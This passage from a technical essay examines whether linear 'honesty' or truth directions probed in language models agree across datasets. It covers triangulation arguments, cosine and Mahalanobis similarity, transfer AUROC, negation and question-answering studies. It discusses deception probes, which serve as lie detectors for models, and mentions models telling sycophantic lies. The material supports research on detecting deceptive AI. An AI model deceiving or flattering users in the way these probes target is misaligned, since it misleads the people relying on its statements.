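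This is partly right. A single method with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises even odds to a probability of about 0.95, compared with 0.9 for two independent methods with a ratio of 3. Methods with a ratio of 1 leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. But three independent methods with a ratio of 3 give odds of 27, higher than the 20 from the single good method. Adding one of these weaker methods to the good one raises the odds from 20 to 60. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reject Hudson's argument as it stands because imperfect methods can still be useful.

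Hudson's 2026 paper uses a probabilistic argument against his opponents. If independence is all that matters, he argues, a scientist could repeat one minimally reliable experiment with trivial changes, and its support would rise steadily to the limit. Strong support isn't that easy to get, so he concludes that something must be wrong with his opponents' theory. Kuorikoski and Marchionni had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Repetitions of an experiment are independent in the required sense only if they share no systematic error. When that condition holds, as with unbiased random samples from a population, repeating the method is the right thing to do. Usually it doesn't hold, and every repetition has the same bias. Hudson himself attributes the problem to common causes unrelated to the truth, which is close to their answer.

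His examples of such common causes are more troubling. Suppose ten witnesses at a crime scene report the same six-character licence plate. They can't all have guessed it by luck, but if the driver has a trick plate that displays false characters, all ten are wrong even though they are honest and see perfectly well. Their agreement rules out individual errors of eyesight and memory, but not a deception that affects everyone who looks.

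In another of his examples, the shared mistake is in the concept. Suppose people believe in a kind of animal that includes all dogs and all horses. One procedure identifies its members by their genes, another by their appearance, and a third by asking experts. All three agree about every animal examined, yet there is no such kind. The procedures are arguably right about something, since each animal is either a dog or a horse. But their designers supplied the category, and none of the procedures tested whether it corresponds to a single kind in nature. Hacking avoids this difficulty with "dense body" because the name commits him to so little.

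Hudson's alternative is to use different methods to find out different things. If an object tastes sweet, has a whitish interior and crunches, it is probably an apple, and each observation adds something new. This is good advice, and it resembles Hacking's appeal to biochemistry and microinjection, but it does not replace triangulation because each observation might be an artefact.

Sometimes researchers also cannot establish that any one method is reliable enough to use alone. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2024) discusses the first image of a black hole, which came from eight radio telescopes working together in 2017. The telescopes sampled the incoming signal sparsely, so very many images fit the data, and no comparable instrument existed to check the result. The collaboration therefore reconstructed the image with several analysis methods and treated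 the features on which the methods agreed as more trustworthy. According to Doboszewski and Elder, this approach is most useful at the frontier of a science, where researchers lack established results for testing a single method. All the methods used the same data from the same telescopes, so their agreement is evidence against a fault in one analysis method but does not rule out a fault in the recorded data.

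To interpret agreement between two honesty directions, one must therefore know what varied between the contrast datasets, what stayed the same, and which error agreement would exclude. The topic, wording, task, or operationalization of honesty may vary, while the model, the method of computing the direction, and the source of some examples may stay the same. If two datasets differ only in topic, agreement would be evidence against a direction that merely tracks geography, but not against a confound that both datasets contain.

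## Measuring whether two directions coincide

Two honesty directions never match exactly, because each is estimated from a limited number of texts. Researchers therefore measure how close the two are and compare the result with what unrelated directions would give. They can compare the vectors themselves or test whether a probe from one dataset works on the other.

### Plain cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them:

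$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top} w_B}{\lVert w_A \rVert \, \lVert w_B \rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they are opposite.

If all directions in a $d$-dimensional space are equally likely, independent random directions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B this is about 0.011, so a cosine of 0.1 would be nine standard deviations above chance. Real activations don't meet this assumption, because they vary a lot along a few axes and hardly at all along the rest. Ying and colleagues put the effective number of dimensions in their data below 100 in one place and below 200 in another. One common way to count effective dimensions is to divide the square of the total variance by the sum of the squared variances along the main axes. For example,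 100 equal variances count as 100 dimensions, and two variances of 100 and 1 count as 1.02.

The sampling error in a difference of means is largest along the axes where activations vary most. If the labels were meaningless and the data effectively occupied 100 dimensions, the cosine between two difference-of-means directions would have a spread of about 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 could easily arise by chance. A direct way to find the chance level is to shuffle the labels in both datasets many times and recompute the cosine each time.

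The choice of chance level affects how one reads published results. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, which they describe as near-orthogonal. Activations in their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, have 3,584 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 is 18 standard deviations above chance if all dimensions count equally, but only 3 if the data effectively occupy 100 dimensions. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" is too strong a word for cosines near 0.5.

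### Weighting by the data

Another problem with plain cosine is that it depends on the units of the features. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated features with variances 100 and 1, and two probes have the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. Now suppose we divide the first feature by 10 in every text and multiply the first entry of each direction by 10 to compensate. Both probes give every text the same score as before, but their directions are now (10, 3) and (10, −3), with a cosine of 91/109, or about 0.83. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) makes the general point that an invertible change of coordinates preserves every linear score but changes the angles.

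Ying and colleagues avoid the problem by weighting the cosine by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the data on which they compare the probes. They call the result the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

$$\operatorname{Cos}_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

In the example, the numerator is 1 × 100 × 1 + 3 × 1 × (−3) = 91, and each square root is $\sqrt{109}$. The result is again about 0.83, the same in either set of units.

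The two probes score a text $x$ as $w_A^{\top}x$ and $w_B^{\top}x$. Across the comparison data, these scores have covariance $w_A^{\top}\Sigma w_B$ and variances $w_A^{\top}\Sigma w_A$ and $w_B^{\top}\Sigma w_B$, so the Mahalanobis cosine is their Pearson correlation. The probes in the example weight the second feature differently, but that feature varies so little that their scores are still strongly correlated.

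Researchers can also measure this correlation directly from the scores. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) does this for deception probes built from 16 differently worded prompts. Across all evaluation samples, the outputs of one group of probes had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, which the paper takes as a sign of a shared direction. But a correlation across all samples also reflects differences unrelated to deception. If one evaluation set consists of formal replies and another of casual ones, two probes that both respond to formality will have correlated scores even if they rank the lies within each set quite differently.

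### Predicting transfer

Ying and colleagues took pairs of datasets, trained a probe on one and tested it on the other. They then measured how well each cosine between that probe and the test dataset's own probe predicted the AUROC. The $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line fit to the cosine accounts for, was 0.98 for the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.56 for the plain cosine. Azizian and colleagues found a weaker relationship for the plain cosine, with an $R^2$ of 0.35, though they measured transfer as the loss in AUROC relative to a probe trained on the test dataset.

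Plain cosine does badly partly because it fully counts a probe's weights in the thousands of dimensions along which the data barely vary. Those weights are mostly noise and hardly affect the probe's scores. In Ying and colleagues' data, for example, the plain cosine between the directions for definitional and empirical statements is near zero, although the transfer AUROC is 0.99.

Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of the fit to future work, but some algebra accounts for much of it. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class averages in the test data. Suppose the test dataset's own probe is the linear discriminant, $w_B = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Then $w_A^{\top}\Sigma w_B = w_A^{\top}\delta$, which is the gap between the average scores that the transferred probe gives to the two classes. If $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two probes' scores,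 it follows that

$$\operatorname{Cos}_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\delta / \sigma_A}{w_B^{\top}\delta / \sigma_B}.$$

The Mahalanobis cosine is thus the transferred probe's class separation as a fraction of the best linear probe's on the same data. If the two classes are the same size, their scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the best probe is nearly perfect, then a cosine of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, a cosine of 0.5 to about 0.79, and a cosine of 0.8 to about 0.97. A cosine of −0.5 corresponds to about 0.21, which means the probe tends to rank the two classes in reverse.

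The equation is only approximate for Ying and colleagues' main results, because they used logistic regression. They also ran simulations with five kinds of artificial data, in which the Mahalanobis cosine had an $R^2$ of at least 0.957 and the plain cosine had one of at most 0.553. The simulations used linear discriminant analysis for the reference probe, so the Mahalanobis cosine's close fit follows roughly from the algebra.

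The 0.98 is therefore good evidence that the Mahalanobis cosine is the right measure of similarity for probes, but it does little to show that two directions coincide. Transfer AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine measure nearly the same thing, so high values of both are only slightly stronger evidence than a high value of one.

### Coinciding on a population of texts

Because $\Sigma$ comes from a particular set of texts, the same two directions can have different Mahalanobis cosines on different data. With variances of 100 and 1, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.83. If the variances are 1 and 100 instead, it is (1 − 900)/901, or about −0.998, because the second set of texts varies mostly in the feature where the two directions have opposite signs. A claim that two directions coincide therefore only makes sense for a specified population of texts.

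The comparison can also depend on the test dataset. Transfer from A to B corresponds to a cosine weighted by B's covariance, while transfer from B to A corresponds to one weighted by A's, so the two can differ.

When the comparison dataset is small, the Mahalanobis cosine cannot detect some disagreements between probes. The covariance matrix of $n$ texts has nonzero variance in at most $n-1$ dimensions. Four of Ying and colleagues' datasets contain about 1,200 statements each, so within each one, at least 6,993 of the 8,192 dimensions have no variance. Two probes could disagree in all of those dimensions without lowering their Mahalanobis cosine. This is harmless if future texts resemble those in the dataset, but other kinds of text may vary in those dimensions.

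The random directions that had plain cosines of about 0.011 also have more widely spread Mahalanobis cosines. If the comparison data effectively occupy 100 dimensions, the spread is about 0.1, so a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.15 is weak evidence that two directions are related.

The choice of population depends on the purpose. Someone building a lie detector should use text like the text the detector will run on. For finding out what two directions have in common, texts that have one candidate property without the other are better. On a collection of plain truths and plain lies, a direction for falsity and a direction for intent to deceive would produce highly correlated scores.

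### What transfer can show

Transfer AUROC is the most practical measure of agreement because it shows whether a probe works on new data. However, one cannot safely infer from high transfer that a model has one honesty direction, or from low transfer that it has several.

Suppose the true statements in a dataset have activations (5, 4) and (4, 5) and the false ones have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two probes with the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate the classes perfectly, and their scores have a correlation of 0.88. In a second dataset, the true statements have activations (5, 1) and (4, 0) and the false ones have (1, 5) and (0, 4). The first probe still has an AUROC of 1, but the second now has an AUROC of 0. If the first feature were truth and the second familiarity, the second probe would have separated the first dataset only because the true statements there were also the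 familiar ones.

Something similar happens in real models. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on several domains together, removed its direction from the activations and trained a new probe. Repeating this gave five mutually orthogonal directions that each classified statements accurately across the domains. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that information about deception was spread over many weak directions, and that combining three to five of them gave an AUROC above 0.90. Two probes could therefore both detect deception well using different mixtures of these directions.

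A probe can transfer poorly even when two datasets share a direction, because it usually combines general features with features specific to its training data. Suppose true and false statements in dataset A differ by 1 on a general truth feature and by 3 on a feature of A's topic. The difference-of-means direction weights these features 1 and 3. In dataset B, the classes again differ by 1 on the general feature, but the topical feature varies at random with a standard deviation of 3. The weight of 3 turns this variation into noise with a standard deviation of 9, much larger than the gap of 1 between the classes. If the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC on B is only about 0.53. A probe that used only the general feature would work almost perfectly on both datasets, provided that the feature varied little within each class.

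Ying and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that general truth directions exist but that training on one dataset fails to find them. Some of their single-dataset probes transferred badly, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

Joint training could also succeed without any common feature. If one feature separates the classes in dataset A and is constant in B, and another does the reverse, the sum of their directions separates the classes in both datasets. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of their separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the datasets, as expected if each probe's direction had little effect on the other datasets. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions might be superpositions of specific ones. They count a direction as general if it encodes truth across domains, so a sum would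 qualify even if the datasets had nothing in common. A better test is to leave one dataset out of the joint training and test the direction on it, since a sum of specific directions would then include none specific to that dataset.

### Different directions from the same dataset

Agreement between datasets is hard to interpret without knowing how much two methods agree on a single dataset. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five types of deception probe on Llama 3.1 8B. They used instruction pairs built from 306 true facts, with the last five words of each fact removed so that it could still end truthfully or falsely.

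Two of the probes used the difference of means and three used logistic regression. Some used only the last token of the reply, some averaged over all its tokens, and one learned which tokens to give more weight (attention). Bajwa and Poesio tested all five on held-out examples of the kind used in training and on two other deception datasets, AI Liar and Roleplaying. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the scenario before them differs, while Roleplaying keeps the scenario the same and varies the replies.

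| Probe | AUROC on held-out training examples | AUROC on AI Liar | AUROC on Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Difference of means, average | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Logistic regression, average | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

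Results on the training kind of example gave no basis for choosing between the last four probes, but on Roleplaying their AUROCs range from 0.554 to 0.706. That gap is well outside the error margins of about 0.04, although the smaller differences in that column are not. With both new datasets pooled, the range is 0.571 to 0.722. Different ideas of deception can't explain the spread, because all five probes were built from the same idea and the same training texts.

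Two estimators can give different directions even when they use the same data. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the difference of means and the linear discriminant point the same way only if the mean difference is an eigenvector of the within-class scatter matrix, meaning that multiplying it by that matrix leaves its direction unchanged. Suppose the class averages differ by (10, 1) on two uncorrelated features with within-class variances of 100 and 1. The discriminant divides each difference by its variance, giving (0.1, 1), which has a plain cosine of about 0.20 with the difference of means. If the classes are normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.84 for the discriminant and 0.76 for the difference of means.

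Methods with nearly the same arithmetic produce similar directions. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) computed truthfulness directions from six questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. The plain mean of the difference vectors was closely aligned with the mean taken after scaling every vector to the same length. Both were much less similar to the direction from principal component analysis. The two means differ only in how much weight each pair gets, so their agreement is weak evidence about truthfulness.

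Even two difference-of-means vectors can point in different directions if researchers collect the activations differently. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two such vectors, built from the same questions and intended to make models' written reasoning more faithful. Their cosine was 0.80 on Gemma 3 12B, 0.26 on Gemma 3 4B and −0.01 on Qwen 3.5 9B. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, but equal steering effects are not evidence of equal directions. In the same paper, vectors found by optimization had cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value with either difference-of-means vector, yet steered the models about as well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that many geometrically different vectors produce the same behaviour.

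### Sample noise

A different sample of the same kind of text would also give a somewhat different direction. Said, Oguntade and colleagues measured this for sentiment in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), using pairs of pleased and annoyed messages. They split fifteen topics into two groups, computed a direction from each, took the cosine between the two directions, and averaged it over many splits. For English messages on one Gemma 4 model, this split-half agreement was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression. When they averaged over tokens instead of using the last one, agreement fell to 0.724 and 0.182, respectively.

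Logistic regression is less stable partly because many different directions can fit the training data perfectly when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Small changes in the sample can then greatly change which direction it finds. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts tested, using far fewer examples than the network had dimensions. Classification can still beat chance when split-half agreement is low. For Yoruba messages on the same Gemma model, Said and colleagues found a split-half agreement of only 0.101 for the difference of means, while a logistic regression probe at the same layer was right 62.5% of the time, against a chance level of 50%.

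Split-half agreement gives a rough idea of how similar two directions could be if the only difference between them were noise. If the halves of a dataset agree to a degree $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the whole as $2r/(1+r)$, because doubling the sample halves the noise variance. For two datasets A and B with the same underlying direction and independent errors, the expected cosine is then

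$$\sqrt{\frac{2r_A}{1+r_A} \times \frac{2r_B}{1+r_B}}.$$

If two datasets defined the same honesty direction and each had a split-half agreement of 0.858, the expected cosine between their estimated directions would be about 0.92. At an agreement of 0.516 it would be 0.68, and at 0.182 only 0.31. A plain cosine of 0.3 could therefore mean that the two directions are largely different, or that they are the same and both datasets are too small to locate it. Readers can't tell which if a paper reports the cosine without a split-half figure.

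Said and colleagues warn that this reference value is not a strict ceiling. They translated messages from Hausa and Yoruba into English and back, and compared directions from the originals with directions from the translations. All fifteen cosines were above the reference, and in one case the cosine was 0.889 and the reference 0.814. The originals and translations have the same topics and content, so the errors in the two directions are not independent. The error they share is $c$ from the analysis of triangulation, and it raises agreement above what the common direction alone would produce.

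A direction can also be stable but capture the wrong property. In an early layer of another model, Said and colleagues found a direction for Yoruba sentiment with a split-half agreement of 0.943, but it had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.

### Layers, tokens and settings

Researchers usually pick the layer where their probe works best, and that layer differs between datasets. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception and layer 19 for sycophancy. A comparison of vectors from these layers would be hard to interpret, because the model may represent the same property differently at different depths. Both vectors should come from the same layer, and the test should preferably be repeated at other layers. Azizian and colleagues repeated their comparison at two layers and two token positions, with similar results.

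The best token position also depends on the texts. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word, so probes that used the last token did best, while averaging over tokens diluted the difference. For deception, logistic regression worked much better with averaging. If one dataset's examples differ in their last word and another's differ throughout, any fixed choice of token position will suit one dataset better and may make the two directions appear to agree less.

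Even the strength of logistic regression's penalty on large weights can change a conclusion. Ying and colleagues found that training base Llama models into chat models made the direction for sycophantic lying less similar to their other truth directions. In two Qwen models, they found this drop in similarity only when they raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 1.

Researchers can unintentionally produce agreement through these choices. Ying and colleagues selected their layer, estimator, token rule and penalty by how well probes transferred among their five main truth datasets, so the transfer they report among those five is partly a result of the selection. Van Fraassen similarly suspected that microscopists had adjusted one instrument to match another. The selection is unlikely to explain AUROCs near 1, and it doesn't affect results on datasets not used in the tuning. Said and colleagues avoided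 the problem by choosing the layer on ten topics and measuring agreement on the other fifteen.

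## Truth datasets that differ in topic, wording and task

Honesty directions should agree most when every dataset contrasts true text with false text and only the topic, wording or task changes. Researchers rarely disagree about the labels in such datasets, because the labels don't depend on what a speaker believes or intends. If these directions diverge, directions built from datasets about lying are unlikely to agree more closely.

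### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested them on statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". The two datasets share almost no vocabulary. In LLaMA-2 13B and 70B, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words correctly with each of three training methods. Transfer was generally worse in the 7B model.

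They also tested whether such a direction affects the model's output. While the model labelled Spanish statements TRUE or FALSE, they added a direction computed from statements about cities to its activations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the difference-of-means direction moved the verdict on false statements 77% of the way towards the verdict on true ones, and subtracting it moved the verdict on true statements 90% of the way in the other direction. This suggests that the direction tracks more than geography, but not necessarily truth, because a direction computed from text that varied only in the likelihood of its last word moved the verdicts 70% and 54% of the way, respectively.

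### The word "not"

The first serious failure of transfer involved negation. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested classifiers that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on true and false statements. The classifiers failed on statements containing "not", losing roughly 20% of their accuracy, according to Azizian and colleagues. A probe for truth should be able to handle negation, which changes one word and swaps the label.

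Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities is opposite to the direction for the negated statements. The two directions are roughly at right angles by layer 12 and align in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent a close association between a city and a country, and that something more like truth becomes prominent later.

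In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, which explains the pattern well. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their idea can be written as

$$x = x_0 + \tau g + \tau p\, a,$$

where $g$ is a general truth direction, $a$ is a direction whose sign depends on negation, and $x_0$ is everything else. In the city statements, $\tau p$ is 1 exactly when the city is in the country named. "Paris is in France" is true and affirmative, and "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so both have a product of 1. The direction $a$ may therefore be the association that Marks and Tegmark had in mind.

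The difference of means is $2(g + a)$ for affirmative statements and $2(g - a)$ for negated ones. If $g$ and $a$ are at right angles, the cosine between these differences is

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2 - \lVert a \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

It is negative when $a$ is longer than $g$, zero when they are equally long, and positive when $g$ is longer. So the directions can go from opposed to aligned simply because $g$ grows relative to $a$. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $a$ and leaves $2g$, which would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better when trained on both.

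In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the test at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on affirmative city statements separated true from false statements of that kind almost perfectly. On the negated versions, its AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones, and it transferred well only from the middle layers on. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. If these shares are proportional to squared lengths, the formula gives a cosine of about −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage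 in the model's processing.

Transfer to negation also depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested each on the negated statements for the same topic. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold, but the trend agrees with Marks and Tegmark's finding that transfer improves with scale.

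Directions from two datasets of affirmative statements can therefore agree because both track something other than truth. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, a direction from city statements mostly tracks whether two names belong together, and a direction from Spanish translations might track much the same thing. A set of negated statements exposes this problem, while more affirmative topics would not.

### Two opposed findings about question answering

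Azizian and colleagues conclude that a model has several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent". Their probes for seven question-answering datasets predict whether a model's answer is correct, which a language model judges against reference answers. The probes for three datasets of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) transferred to one another, and the cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7. The probes for biology questions and mathematical word problems did not transfer well.

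A probe trained on six datasets did not work as well on the seventh as that dataset's own probe. The best weighted combination of the six directions also did worse, as did a mixture of 16 small neural networks. When Azizian and colleagues used a penalty that sets many of a probe's weights to zero, most pairs of probes shared fewer than 15% of their nonzero weights. This low overlap may overstate how much the probes differ, because when several entries of an activation carry the same information, such a penalty may keep one of them almost arbitrarily.

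*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower similarity between correctness directions built from school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across five models with up to 8 billion parameters, no pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero. But these are plain cosines, which can be low even when transfer is good. Ying and colleagues found almost perfect transfer between two kinds of statement whose directions had a plain cosine near zero.

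Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first reproduced the failure with a probe trained on TruthfulQA. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, it classified 82% of new TruthfulQA examples correctly, but averaged only 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained one probe on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. It reached about 70% on the same eight datasets, which came from three kinds of task absent from the training data. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 65%. On Mistral 7B, the probe reached 77%.

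Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, while 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This makes sense if each dataset's direction combines a feature common to all the datasets with one specific to that dataset. Suppose the common feature has strength 1, and the specific features each have strength 3 and are at right angles to one another. Averaging the directions from 41 datasets leaves the common feature at 1 but reduces the specific features to a combined strength of $3/\sqrt{41}$, about 0.47. More examples from the same dataset would reduce sampling noise but leave its specific feature at 3.

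Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on questions with answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes transferred to the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. For TriviaQA, the researchers sampled 20 answers per question from the model, and 55.29% of the answers were correct. One probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were correct. So it accepted 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones.

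The gap between those two percentages allows a rough comparison of the conflicting findings. It is 0 for a useless probe and 100 for a perfect one, but it also depends on the cut-off. Bao and colleagues' probe has a gap of about 28 points. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, their probes accepted on average 52% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones, a gap of 18 points. Liu and colleagues' accuracy of 70% corresponds to a gap of about 41 points if the two classes are equally large.

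| Work | Training data | Answers that the probe scored | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | Six question-answering datasets | The model's own | 18 |
| Bao and colleagues | Simple statements about six topics | The model's own (TriviaQA) | 28 |
| Liu and colleagues, TruthfulQA only | One dataset | Mostly supplied by the researchers | 9 |
| Liu and colleagues, many datasets | 41 datasets | Mostly supplied by the researchers | 41 |

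The papers' results disagree less than their conclusions do. Azizian et al. and Liu et al. both found that a probe trained on one dataset often fails on others. None of the probes in the table comes close to 100 on a new task. The studies also differ in model, number of training datasets and the part of the network they probed, so the table can't show which difference matters most.

### Correct answers and true statements

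Azizian and colleagues label whether the model's own answer is correct, while Marks and Tegmark label whether a supplied statement is true. Poulis and colleagues treat these as separate lines of research, one about a model's output and the other about its input. Marks and Tegmark exclude question answering from their definition of truth, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value under it.

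Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Its answer "Sydney" is labeled "incorrect", but it is an honest mistake because it matches the model's default belief. A probe that perfectly detected whether text agrees with the model's beliefs would classify the answer as true. Predicting the mistake requires a different signal, perhaps one that reflects the model's uncertainty. Azizian and colleagues describe their probes as a way to quantify uncertainty. The signs that a model is about to make a mistake may well differ between a biology question and a word problem, even if the model represents the truth of supplied statements along a single direction.

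In a hypothetical sample of 100 answers, 55 are correct and 45 are wrong. Of the wrong answers, 30 match the model's beliefs and 15 contradict them because sampling happened to pick an unlikely word. A perfect probe for agreement with belief would give those 15 a low score and the other 85 the same high score. Its AUROC for correctness would be 15/45 plus half of 30/45, or about 0.67, even though it made no errors about belief. Bao and colleagues' probe rejected about 16 wrong answers per 100, which is consistent with it detecting agreement with belief but doesn't confirm it, because they did not check what the model believed.

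Labels cannot explain every failure, though, because Poulis and colleagues used only supplied statements and still found limits to transfer. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on simple city statements transferred well to negations and to conjunctions of two statements. It did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained usable information about truth that the first probe did not detect.

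Arithmetic gave a similar result. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, negations and conjunctions about cities, but did much worse on equations with two or three operations. The number of steps needed to check a statement seems to matter more here than its topic. Harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out an effect of length.

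### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth across their datasets, which cover definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics ("I told the jury the correct information"). The labels for the ethical examples indicate whether the behaviour is acceptable, not whether the sentence is true.

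In Llama 3.3 70B, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the other four, though not to sycophantic lies. The transfer to fiction suggests that the probes do not simply track whether a sentence matches the real world, since characters like Frodo don't exist. The transfer to ethics is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model represents truth very abstractly or that the probes track something broader, such as whether a reader would approve of the sentence. As agreement spreads to more kinds of example, it becomes less clear that truth is what those examples have in common.

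To find out what the five kinds of truth share, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that removes the linear information about one label from a model's activations. After LEACE is applied to one kind, its true and false examples have the same average activation, so a linear probe can do no better than chance on them. The researchers removed one kind at a time, retrained probes on the others and tested transfer again. The new probes still separated their own examples perfectly, but they now transferred to only some of the other datasets. Which datasets they transferred to depended on the kind removed and the kind used for training.

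For example, suppose there are three features, and true and false statements differ by (1, 0, 0) in dataset A, (1, 1, 0) in B, (0, 1, 0) in C and (1, 0, 1) in D. A probe trained on B transfers to all the others. Removing the first feature, which is all that separates the classes in A, changes the difference to (0, 1, 0) in B and (0, 0, 1) in D, and leaves C unchanged. B, C and D remain separable, but a new probe trained on B transfers to C and not to D. The original probe therefore transferred from B to D only because of the feature both share with A.

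The example also shows that two directions can each agree with a third without agreeing with each other. The directions for A and B have a cosine of about 0.71, as do those for B and C, but those for A and C are at right angles. In a long chain of datasets, the directions for all neighbours could agree while those at the two ends are at right angles. To establish a shared direction, one has to compare all the pairs or test a single direction on all the datasets.

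Ying and colleagues also removed directions step by step, starting with those that worked on every dataset. They then extracted six directions from the definitional, empirical and fictional statements together, and finally four from each dataset alone. These dataset-specific directions did well on their own dataset but were close to chance on the others. In a separate calculation based on the transfer and erasure results, subspaces common to three to six datasets accounted for the largest share of the structure. On this evidence, some truth directions are shared by all the datasets, some are shared by a few, and some are specific to one, so the question of whether the model has one truth direction or many is too simple.

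### Asking the model for a verdict

Most of these probes use statements that the model only reads. Poulis and colleagues compared this with prompts that ask the model to judge the statement. One begins "Is the following correct?", another asks whether the statement is true or false, and a third asks "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" Each then gives the statement and ends with "Answer:".

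Directions from the differently worded instructions were very similar to one another, but the direction from the first instruction generally had a low cosine with the direction from the bare statement. For simple facts, negations and conjunctions, the two were almost at right angles. Because the probes take the activation at the last token, which is a full stop for the bare statement and a colon after "Answer" for the instructed version, Poulis and colleagues also replaced the colon with a full stop. They found consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge. Probes trained on bare city statements also did much worse on the instructed version at certain layers, and probes for counting lost a lot of performance throughout.

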